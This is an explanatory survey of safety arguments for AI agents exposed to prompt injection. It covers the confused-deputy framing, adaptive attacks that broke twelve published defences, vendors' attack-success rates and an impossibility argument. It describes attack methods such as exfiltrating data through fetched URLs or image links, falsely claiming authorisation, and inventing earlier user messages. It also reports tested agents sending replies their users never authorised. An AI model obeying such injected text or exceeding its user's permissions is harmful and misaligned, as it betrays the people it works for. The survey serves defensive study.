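# Safety arguments for AI agents whose instructions can be hijacked

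## Hijacked instructions and safety cases: the basics

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send email, fetch web pages, run code or change files, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, names three kinds: the company that trains the model, the operator (typically a business that builds a product on it) and the user. Text from anywhere else, such as a web page, a shared document or a tool result, carries no authority. If an email contains an instruction, Askell and colleagues want the model to take that fact into account and keep doing what its principals asked.

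A model has principal loyalty if it pursues only its principals' goals, whatever it reads. Prompt injection breaks this loyalty. An attacker places instructions in text the model reads, and the model acts on them as if a principal had given them. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions to the model. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* reports the US standards agency's definition, which covers any prompt by which a user gets the model to take unintended or unauthorised actions. In the indirect form, the attacker writes an email, a web page or a CV and waits for somebody's agent to read it, without using the system themselves. The indirect form is the more pressing one for agents because much of what people want agents to do involves reading strangers' text. Untrusted content is any text that an attacker may have written or altered.

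A program around the model, often called the harness, assembles one long text from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of the tools and the results of the tool calls so far. The model continues that text. When it writes a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the result and has the model continue again. A stranger's email enters the text as one of these results. If the email contains an instruction and the model writes a tool call to carry it out, the harness runs that call like any other.

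*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives two small examples of what can go wrong. In the first, Alice asks her assistant to summarise an email. The assistant looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task does not need. The email comes from an attacker, and it gets the model to request a page on the attacker's server with the account number written into the address. The request itself delivers the number, whatever the server sends back, and Alice may still get a good summary.

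In the second case, Alice has told her assistant to handle meeting requests, which means sending her calendar to anyone who emails a genuine request. Here the stranger's text is supposed to influence what the assistant does, and the assistant needs the same tool an attacker would want to use. If an email that isn't a meeting request gets the assistant to send the calendar anyway, the assistant has gone beyond what Alice authorised, although the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. It would be much worse if the reply also included something else the assistant had access to.

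### No boundary between instructions and data

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which explains why models follow injected instructions. The NCSC's technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C, writes that security professionals tend to assume they have met the problem before, and he thinks this assumption is dangerous.

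Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then extend the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries fix this completely. The program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine always treats the text as a value rather than as part of the command. This works because the engine carries out instructions but only stores or compares data.

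A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and the operator's rules and the stranger's email are both part of that sequence. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions over data, mark the data in its input, or run a detector over incoming text. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay the distinction on a technology that lacks it, and concludes that prompt injection may well never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is.

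The comparison with SQL injection misleads in practice because it sends people looking for an equivalent of the parameterised query. A team that believes in such a fix may buy a product that promises to stop prompt injection, or block a list of known attack phrases, although an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into much of the web with few protections. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. Better defaults eventually made such breaches rare. David C expects a similar wave if developers now build language models into most applications in the same way, but with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

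Training can teach a model something like the missing boundary, though. OpenAI trains its models to trust system messages over developers, developers over users, and users over anything a tool returns. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training tasks that are built from conflicts between these levels and are simple enough for a short program to grade. After this training, a small model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.91 on a benchmark in which users try to override a developer's instructions. The model also became better at resisting malicious instructions in tool results, on two separate tests.

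These gains are real, and they are compatible with the NCSC's position, since David C also recommends measures that make attacks harder. But OpenAI obtained a strong tendency, whereas a parameterised query gives a guarantee, and the difference matters when somebody tries repeatedly. If 0.91 is the share of attacks that fail and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends eight emails has a better than even chance that at least one works (the chance that all eight fail is 0.91 to the eighth power, or about 0.47). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from the failures should do better than that.

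### The confused deputy

David C prefers to classify prompt injection as an older problem, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 story about events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, and Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite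 the billing information.

No line of code was faulty, and Hardy finds each obvious repair inadequate. The compiler could refuse file names in its home directory, but a customer might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. He preferred to use capabilities, single objects that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer who wanted output in a file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and no customer held one for the billing file.

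Alice's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has her authority to read her account number and to fetch pages, and the attacker's email supplies the address. The tool allows the request because the assistant is permitted to fetch pages. The two cases differ in how they can be fixed. An engineer can rewrite a compiler so that each write names the authority behind it, but nobody knows how to make a language model keep track of whose authority lies behind each step of its output. That is why David C calls models inherently confusable. The system as a whole may still be fixable, because the harness and the tools are ordinary programs and Hardy's remedy can still apply to them.

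### The premise

Suppose an attacker writes some of what the model reads, knows which defences are in place, and can always make the model pursue any goal they choose. They cannot change the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the code around the model. Once the model reads the attacker's text, it may be a hijacked model, one that is pursuing a goal an attacker inserted through its inputs.

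This premise is deliberately more pessimistic than the evidence for any particular model. Most injection attempts against a well-trained model fail. But Dongol notes that adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs and refines against the particular defence in place, have got past twelve recent defences. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. An argument that holds under this premise also does not need redoing each time somebody finds a new attack or releases a new model. The drawback is that the premise may rule out agents that would have gone wrong very rarely.

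"Any goal" includes more than stealing data. A hijacked model can delete files, leave instructions for itself in a memory that a later session will read, or do nothing visible except write Alice a false summary. No check on tool calls catches the false summary, because Alice asked to be shown a summary. The premise also helps the defender, because the attacker cannot control the model before it has read any untrusted content. The order in which an agent reads and acts can therefore matter a great deal.

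Two other failures look similar to hijacking but need different evidence. One is a model whose training gave it bad goals. Askell and colleagues accept that this could happen to Claude, and give it as a reason for wanting the model not to undermine human oversight. Such a goal is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it from the start of every session, and in the worst case the model behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. A hijacked model got its goal from a text it read, perhaps a minute ago, and a copy that read a different text does not share it. A developer could prove that training left a model with no bad goals and still know very little about how it will respond to an attacker's email.

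The other is a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to break the developer's rules, for instance by passing off their own text as the operator's. Direct prompt injection overlaps with this. A jailbreaking user is a principal who exceeds their rights, usually harming the developer or third parties, whereas the victim of indirect injection is the user. Some defences against one do not work against the other. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest that a developer might address jailbreaks by showing that its moderation policies stop users from trying variations until one works. Suspending accounts does little against someone who attacks Alice's assistant by writing to Alice, because they can test variations on their own assistant, using emails that look like ordinary test data, and send her only the final version.

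### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Six British industries already rely on safety cases, and Clymer and colleagues worked out what one might look like for advanced AI. They focus on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and their example of an acceptable probability is 0.1% over the system's deployment period. The same method applies to much smaller harms, such as a leaked account number. The developer defines the system and its setting, specifies unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and then argues that neither the system's parts nor their interactions will produce those outcomes.

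For Alice's first assistant, the claim might be that it will never send her account number to anyone she has not chosen. The argument is that the model follows only its principals, and none of them has asked it to send the number anywhere. The evidence is tests in which the model read thousands of emails containing planted instructions and obeyed none of them. A defeater is a reason that, if true, undermines a claim. Here one would be that real attackers refine their emails against this model, which the test emails did not reflect. This would remove the reason for believing that the assistant won't leak the number, without showing that it will.

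People who want a safety case to succeed have trouble finding defeaters, and evaluators can miss a threat that the developer left out. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, to be read alongside the developer's case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise expects the evidence to show that a well-motivated red team, engaged by a developer or regulator, tried to break the safety measures and failed.

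Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the system might cause harm if left free but cannot under the restrictions placed on it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is that an AI adviser at least as credible as a human expert vouches for the system's safety.

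An inability argument does not depend on the system's loyalty to its principal, since a system that cannot do a thing cannot do it for an attacker either. This argument is unavailable for Alice's assistants, because leaking her account number takes one tool call, and any model able to do the job can make that call. A trustworthiness argument, like the one in the example above, depends entirely on loyalty, and under the premise it fails as soon as the model reads an untrusted email. A deference argument has the same weakness, because it requires a trustworthy adviser, and an adviser that examines records of an agent's work may be reading the attacker's text as well.

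Control arguments handle hijacking best, because they already assume that some users and models are pursuing their best strategy for causing harm. The exception is a common arrangement in which the restriction is itself a model, a "watchdog" that reviews what the agent does. Clymer and colleagues point out that the watchdog's reliability then needs its own trustworthiness argument. They also warn that one jailbreak might both corrupt the agent and disable its watchdogs, and they call arguments that rest on such a pair particularly dubious because the two share so many inputs. An injected email can do the same if the watchdog has to read it to judge the agent's response.

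As AI systems grow more powerful, Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from safety arguments based on inability to ones based on control, then trustworthiness, and finally deference. This shift is awkward for agents that read text from strangers, because the last two kinds of argument are the ones an attacker can invalidate by sending the agent an email.

### Putting the burden on ordinary code

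If the restriction should not be a model, it can be a reference monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. The idea comes from operating systems, where such code has four requirements. There must be no way around it, it must run on every request, the programs it governs must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be simple enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. The first requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the monitor blocks the fetch tool, and the hijacked model writes a summary containing a link to an image. If Alice's screen loads the image automatically, the request carries whatever the model wrote into the address to the attacker's server, and the monitor never checks it. Dongol therefore lists as an assumption that showing the user a reply has no effect an attacker can observe.

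The oldest advice on what the policy should be is least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should hold only the permissions its task requires. Alice's first assistant violates this principle because it has a fetch tool that no summary needs, and she would lose nothing by removing it. David C passes on a stricter version for language models, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what Alice would let the stranger do directly. According to The Record, the rule's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

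The calendar assistant shows this limit. Under the plain form of the rule, it loses access to the calendar as soon as it opens the email, so it can't finish the task. Alice can fix this by giving strangers who ask for a meeting permission to see her calendar, as she intended all along, but then something has to decide whether a given email is a meeting request. She wanted a language model in the first place because fixed code is bad at making that decision.

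How much this matters depends on the system's trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for its safety argument to hold. "Trusted" means that the argument relies on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. For the first assistant, the model can stay out of the trusted base for claims about the account number. The argument relies on the harness, the monitor, the policy and the program that displays the summary, any of which may have ordinary bugs. For the second, if the claim is that only people who ask for a meeting ever receive the calendar, the trusted base includes the model's judgement of what counts as a meeting request. Under the premise, that claim no longer holds. The weaker claim that only the calendar goes out, and only to the person who wrote, can still hold if ordinary code determines both the attachment and the recipient and the model supplies only a yes or no.

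## Twelve defences tested against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences against prompt injection, using stronger attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks got past all twelve defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

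Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

### The defences and what they assume

The simplest defences change only the text the model reads. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model still follows it. RPO adds a passage that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist attacks it has never seen.

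Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor each add a second model that blocks text it classifies as unsafe, and leave the original model unchanged. Model Armor's design is proprietary, but the other three filters are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to produce the key, the system flags the text because it has probably changed the model's behaviour. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs can't have come from the user's request, so MELON attributes it to an injection.

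| Defence | Approach | Success of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | Above 90% |
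| PIGuard | Filtering | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rows are not a ranking, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test, and those tests differ. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. For most of the injection defences, the test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks with simulated tools, some of whose results contain planted instructions. Each percentage is the share of tasks for which the attacker eventually found a text that worked, so a rate of 95% does not mean that 95 out of 100 malicious emails succeed.

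### How the attackers searched

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the promising candidates and uses them to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the model's output. This method was unreliable on text, and they used it only against RPO. The second was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier candidates and another model criticised the results. The third used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model's weights based on what worked. That model was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and it ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case.

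The fourth way was an online contest in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, and together they beat every challenge. On a set of cases that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people in 100%. The 100% is the contestants' combined result, and it may be that no single contestant came close to it. It is still the relevant figure for a widely used product, which has to withstand its most skilled attackers.

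The successful attacks exposed the assumption behind each approach. Repeating the user's request helps if an injection works by distracting the model, but it did little when the model took the attacker's task to be part of the user's. Filters rely on injections looking different from ordinary text, but many successful injections looked like routine office business, and the filters could not have caught them without also blocking a lot of real business. Attacks on the trained models often made the injection appear to come from a more trusted source. MELON relies on an injection having the same effect in both runs, but the search found texts that took effect only in the real run, at first by chance and then deliberately once it had a description of the defence.

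Combining filters did not help much either. Nasr and colleagues continued to get past the model and every detector when they stacked several together.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates a defence

MetaSecAlign shows the problem most clearly. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's own attacks, which are the same for every defence. Nasr and colleagues used the same benchmark but let the attacker search for attacks that worked against MetaSecAlign, and measured a success rate of 96%.

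A fixed test set consists of attacks that worked against earlier models. Developers can see these attacks while they build a defence, and they keep the changes that make the attacks succeed less often. This is tolerable for most uses of machine learning because future inputs, such as new photographs of cats, will look much like the test data. But an attacker has a strong incentive to send something unlike the test set, and can look for it after the defence is finished.

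Even an adaptive test can overstate a defence's strength if it ends too early. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model began with simple attempts that all failed. Partway through training it found a few that partly worked, then quickly improved them into a reliable attack. A tester whose budget ran out in the first phase would have reported a strong defence. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which a model plays the attacker, reads the defender's replies and changes its approach from round to round. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0 and 1%. A test that stops there cannot distinguish a defender that would keep resisting from one that would fail in the next round. The defenders in this benchmark have no memory of earlier rounds, so only the attacker can learn from failed attempts. Email assistants are usually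 in the same position.

Research on image classifiers went through the same cycle about a decade ago. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave protection that soon failed against new alterations. The method that gave meaningful robustness generated new attacks in each round of training, optimised against the current model, but it protected only against the kinds of alteration used in training. Researchers can define a range of small pixel changes mathematically, but nobody has a comparable definition of everything a stranger might write in an email.

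### What the laboratories measure

AI companies now publish their own attack success rates, some broken down by number of attempts. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 did better than its competitors, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose rates reached 92%.

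If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% after ten attempts, and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% after a hundred.

The first figure is close to the measured one, and the second is far above it. The most likely explanation is that some targets are more vulnerable than others, and a simple mixture fits all three measurements. Suppose each attempt has about a one in thirteen chance of succeeding against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%. One attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, ten attempts succeed against 34% of targets, and a hundred succeed against 63%. Other mixtures would also fit, and so would attempts that resemble each other, since a second email based on a failed idea adds little chance of success.

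The 37% of targets that withstood a hundred attempts may still be vulnerable. If one attempt in ten thousand worked against them, the overall success rate at a hundred attempts would be less than half a percentage point higher than if none did, too small a difference to notice. An attacker who made ten thousand attempts would still hijack most of them.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A safety case for an agent that operates a computer this way would be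 badly wrong if it cited the coding result.

Attack success rates fell further during 2026. Digital Applied's (2026) digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. The meaning of these figures depends on the unit. If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, the model is very hard to attack. If it is a share of attempts, and each attempt is equally likely to succeed, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

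The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5, released later in the year, had a 2.0% attack success rate after fifteen attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol, which withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in an earlier model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so all these figures are for models at least one release old.

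### The case for partial defences

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken and deliberately ignored the resources needed to break it. Their attackers had a lot of computing power, and their search had access to a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Somebody attacking Alice's assistant from outside usually sees much less. They may not know whether the assistant read the email, and each failed attempt leaves a copy in her inbox that might alert someone. The reinforcement learning attack made 160 attempts for each test case, which would be conspicuous if they all arrived at one address.

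Attackers can avoid most of this exposure by practising on their own copy of the product. But the copy will lack Alice's other emails, and perhaps her employer's instructions and tools, so an attack that works on the copy may fail against the real target. How often it fails matters to anyone who relies on this argument, and will differ from product to product.

Partial defences also prevent real incidents, because most attackers have fewer resources than a research team. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 emails a year that contain a crude injection. Cutting the success rate per email from 4.7% to 0.5% reduces the expected number of hijackings from 470 to 50. A security team would value that reduction even if one determined attacker could still get through.

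The twelve defences were also mostly added to models from 2025 or earlier, so their failure does not show that the best models of late 2026 would fail nine times out of ten. Developers can now train models against attackers that adapt during training, as researchers working on images have recommended. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Anthropic models on one benchmark is evidence that resistance is improving, whatever the cause.

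These are good reasons to filter what models read and train them to resist attacks, but weaker reasons to give an agent more power. If a company responds to a tenfold drop in the attack rate by connecting the agent to its payment system, its expected loss may well increase. Developers also do not expect the rate to reach zero. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted in its report on Opus 5. This admission is more credible because OpenAI sells agents and would gain from saying the opposite. It also agrees with the NCSC's view, although both are based on judgement and experience, and neither is a proof.

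### What a low rate can support in a safety case

A measured rate supports a claim about the share of tasks in which attackers hijack a model, provided the claim specifies the model version and the attackers' skill, number of attempts and knowledge of the defence. Developers can use the rate to estimate losses from opportunistic attacks, choose between two models, or notice that an update has made things worse. A high rate also conclusively refutes a claim that hijacking is impossible, because one working attack is enough to do so.

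A low rate does not give an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve. If the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded were a random sample of the situations the agent will face, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Real attacks are not a random sample, because the attacker picks the situation and the text, and will pick ones that work. A model could withstand nearly every attack in a test and still have a weakness that someone later finds and uses against every copy.

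Even without this problem, testing would have to demonstrate a very low success rate. Suppose a developer adopts the example threshold from Clymer and colleagues, a 0.1% chance of an unacceptable outcome over the whole deployment, and expects its agents to face a million injection attempts, any one of which could cause that outcome. Each attempt can then have at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion independent attempts with no successes. Success rates of 2% or 0.41% are far above one in a billion, so most of the assurance would have to come from limits on what a hijacked model can do.

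Nasr and colleagues say that evaluators can do no more than try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. The harder they tried, the stronger the evidence that the defence works. AISI's standard is that a well-motivated red team could not break the safety measures, so anyone applying it needs to explain how motivated the team was. In 2025, contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes beat all 40 challenges, and an attacker who can reach a company's payments or customer records may expect to earn far more.

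## The argument that hijacking can never be ruled out

Testing cannot show that a model will resist every attack, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that better training could produce a model that does, at least for agents that work unsupervised and have to act on what they read. They argue that an attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, so the problem would remain even if models had a clear boundary between instructions and data. In one of their examples, an agent receives an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim of approval is true and refuse if it is false, but the email may be word for word the same in both cases.

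### Contextual integrity

The argument builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. On this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although the information is the same. Five parameters describe each flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosures to anything an agent does at somebody's request. For Alice's second assistant, which sends her calendar to people who ask for a meeting, they are:

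- **Sender:** whoever originated the request, here the person who emailed.
- **Receiver:** whoever gets the result, here the same person.
- **Subject:** the people whose data or interests are at stake, here Alice and anyone named in her calendar.
- **Information type:** the data or action requested, here a copy of the calendar.
- **Transmission principle:** the conditions that make the flow legitimate, here Alice's decision to share her calendar with people who want to meet her.

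On this view, a prompt injection gives the agent a false value for one of these parameters, and the action would be appropriate if that value were true. Text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender. A command to disregard earlier instructions falsifies the transmission principle, because its writer has no authority to cancel them. A false claim that the department head has approved the action also falsifies the transmission principle. An attacker can also leave all five parameters unchanged and try to influence the agent's judgement of whether the action is justified, for instance by describing the harm a delay would do to the user.

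OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar shift in real attacks, the most effective of which increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through false pretences). To stop such attacks, a filter that screens incoming text has to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

### The proof

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a formal version. Let w be the true state of the world, including facts the agent can't see. The agent first makes whatever checks its tools and budget allow, and then observes

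O(w) = (z(w), u(w)),

where z(w) is the evidence it has verified and u(w) is all its other information, such as an unconfirmed claim in an email. The observation includes the agent's memory, the conversation so far and every tool result. A function ok(w, a) equals 1 if action a is appropriate in state w and 0 if it is not. The proof takes this function as given, since mathematics cannot settle what the social norms are. The argument then has four steps.

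1. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same thing in two states, one genuine and one false. The action is appropriate in the genuine state and inappropriate in the false state.
2. The agent can base its choice only on what it observes, so it acts with the same probability, q, in both states.
3. Acting in the false state means that the attack succeeds, so the attack success rate is q.
4. Declining to act in the genuine state is a wrongful refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals is 1 − q.

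The two rates add up to 1 under any policy, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A more intelligent model would do no better on this pair of states, and neither would a human assistant with the same email and the same means of checking it.

This makes the result different from two other impossibility proofs of 2026, which concern how people build models and defences. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) shows that a model cannot perfectly prevent injection if it represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. A new architecture could avoid those conditions. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers programs that rewrite a model's input, treat similar prompts similarly and leave safe prompts unchanged. Its proof need not apply to a filter that rejects some prompts outright, but neither such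 a filter nor a new architecture helps an agent that lacks the facts.

### What the trade-off costs

Suppose Alice has told her assistant to confirm meetings whenever a delay would hurt her business. An email asks it to confirm one, and adds that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take its account elsewhere. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this example without figures, so the following costs are only illustrative. Confirming a false request costs Alice $900 in travel and lost work, and refusing a genuine one costs her $100 on average. If a share s of such emails is false, the expected cost per email is

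900 × s × q + 100 × (1 − s) × (1 − q).

This cost is linear in q, so the cheapest policy is nearly always to confirm every such email or to refuse every one. The two policies cost the same when 10% of the emails are false (s = 10%). If 2% are false, confirming them all costs $18 per email and refusing them all costs $98. If 30% are false, confirming costs $270 and refusing costs $70.

A bank setting a fraud threshold does a similar calculation, using the share of fraud in its past data. Here, the attacker has a large influence on s. If the assistant starts refusing when s reaches 10%, an attacker can keep s just below that and have every false request succeed, costing Alice almost $90 per email. An attacker who only wants to harm her can send so many false requests that the assistant starts turning away real clients.

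Alice could have the assistant confirm at random one time in ten, which would make her expected cost $90 whatever the share s is. That is barely better than the $100 she risks by always refusing. If the assistant treats each email as a new case, an attacker who sends twenty also has an 88% chance of getting at least one confirmation.

### What the experiments measured

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, it only mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. They ran all 8,400 emails through two classifiers, both versions of Meta's injection detector Prompt Guard, and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of email. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen email with the false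 claim scores higher than a randomly chosen email without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59.

The test deliberately left out the vocabulary these classifiers learn to detect, so a poor score was likely. But better training would not solve the underlying problem, because the classifier saw only the email, and whether a reply is appropriate depends on what the user has authorised. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes the same point about commands, since the text of a command cannot show whether its source is authentic. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out a related gap in Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, which is that it cannot detect a false claim that contains no instruction.

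The same emails then went to two models that could send replies: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. In half the tests the user had asked only for a summary or something similar, so the correct behaviour was not to reply. In the other half the user had authorised replies. The table gives the share of cases in which each model sent a reply.

| User's instruction | Clause in the email | Llama | SecAlign |
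|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only | False authorisation | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies authorised | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies authorised | False authorisation | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign did worse than the model it was meant to improve. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have suppressed reactions to typical injection patterns, or been designed for a simpler setting in which an agent never acts on outside text. The false authorisation added only three or four percentage points to each model's failure rate, which was already far too high. Both models failed mostly by replying when nobody had asked them to, an error of judgement that has little to do with deception.

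In another test, both models read emails containing 4,300 injections written by people, and were told to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that current safety training can keep a model from engaging properly with outside text, even when the user has asked it to. Because this evidence comes from one pair of models, it's hard to say whether other kinds of safety training would have the same effect.

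In an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a second copy of the model wrote the attack emails, using a judge's feedback after each attempt on which part of the false context the target had accepted. Over 150 scenarios, with up to 45 emails for each, the attacker got the agent to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of cases. The original emails had succeeded in only one case (0.67%). The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

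Most often, the attacker invented an earlier message from the user. The agent had recognised an unsupported claim of permission in the original email as an injection, but treated the invented message as the user's own words. The most effective emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The agent had instructions to send a reply without asking the user whenever it judged one appropriate. Its only tool sent email, so it could not check the user's sent folder for the earlier message. The 96.7% figure is a good estimate for an agent that can neither check past email nor ask the user, but it is probably too high for a product that can do both.

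A second version of the attack allowed persuasion but not made-up permission from the user, and it rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In that version, the agent could check with the user when unsure, so the improvement may have come from those checks, the weaker attack or both. The attack worked 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, though the attacking model sometimes broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

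Two more experiments had no attacker. In the first, a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who later asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with the unpermitted request in 29.9% of 300 scenarios when it was the colleague's first request after the permission, and in 7.0% when it followed a history of permitted requests. The rate fell less for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%, and for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they had not just become reluctant to act. An attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could use the same effect to teach the agent a broader permission than the user intended.

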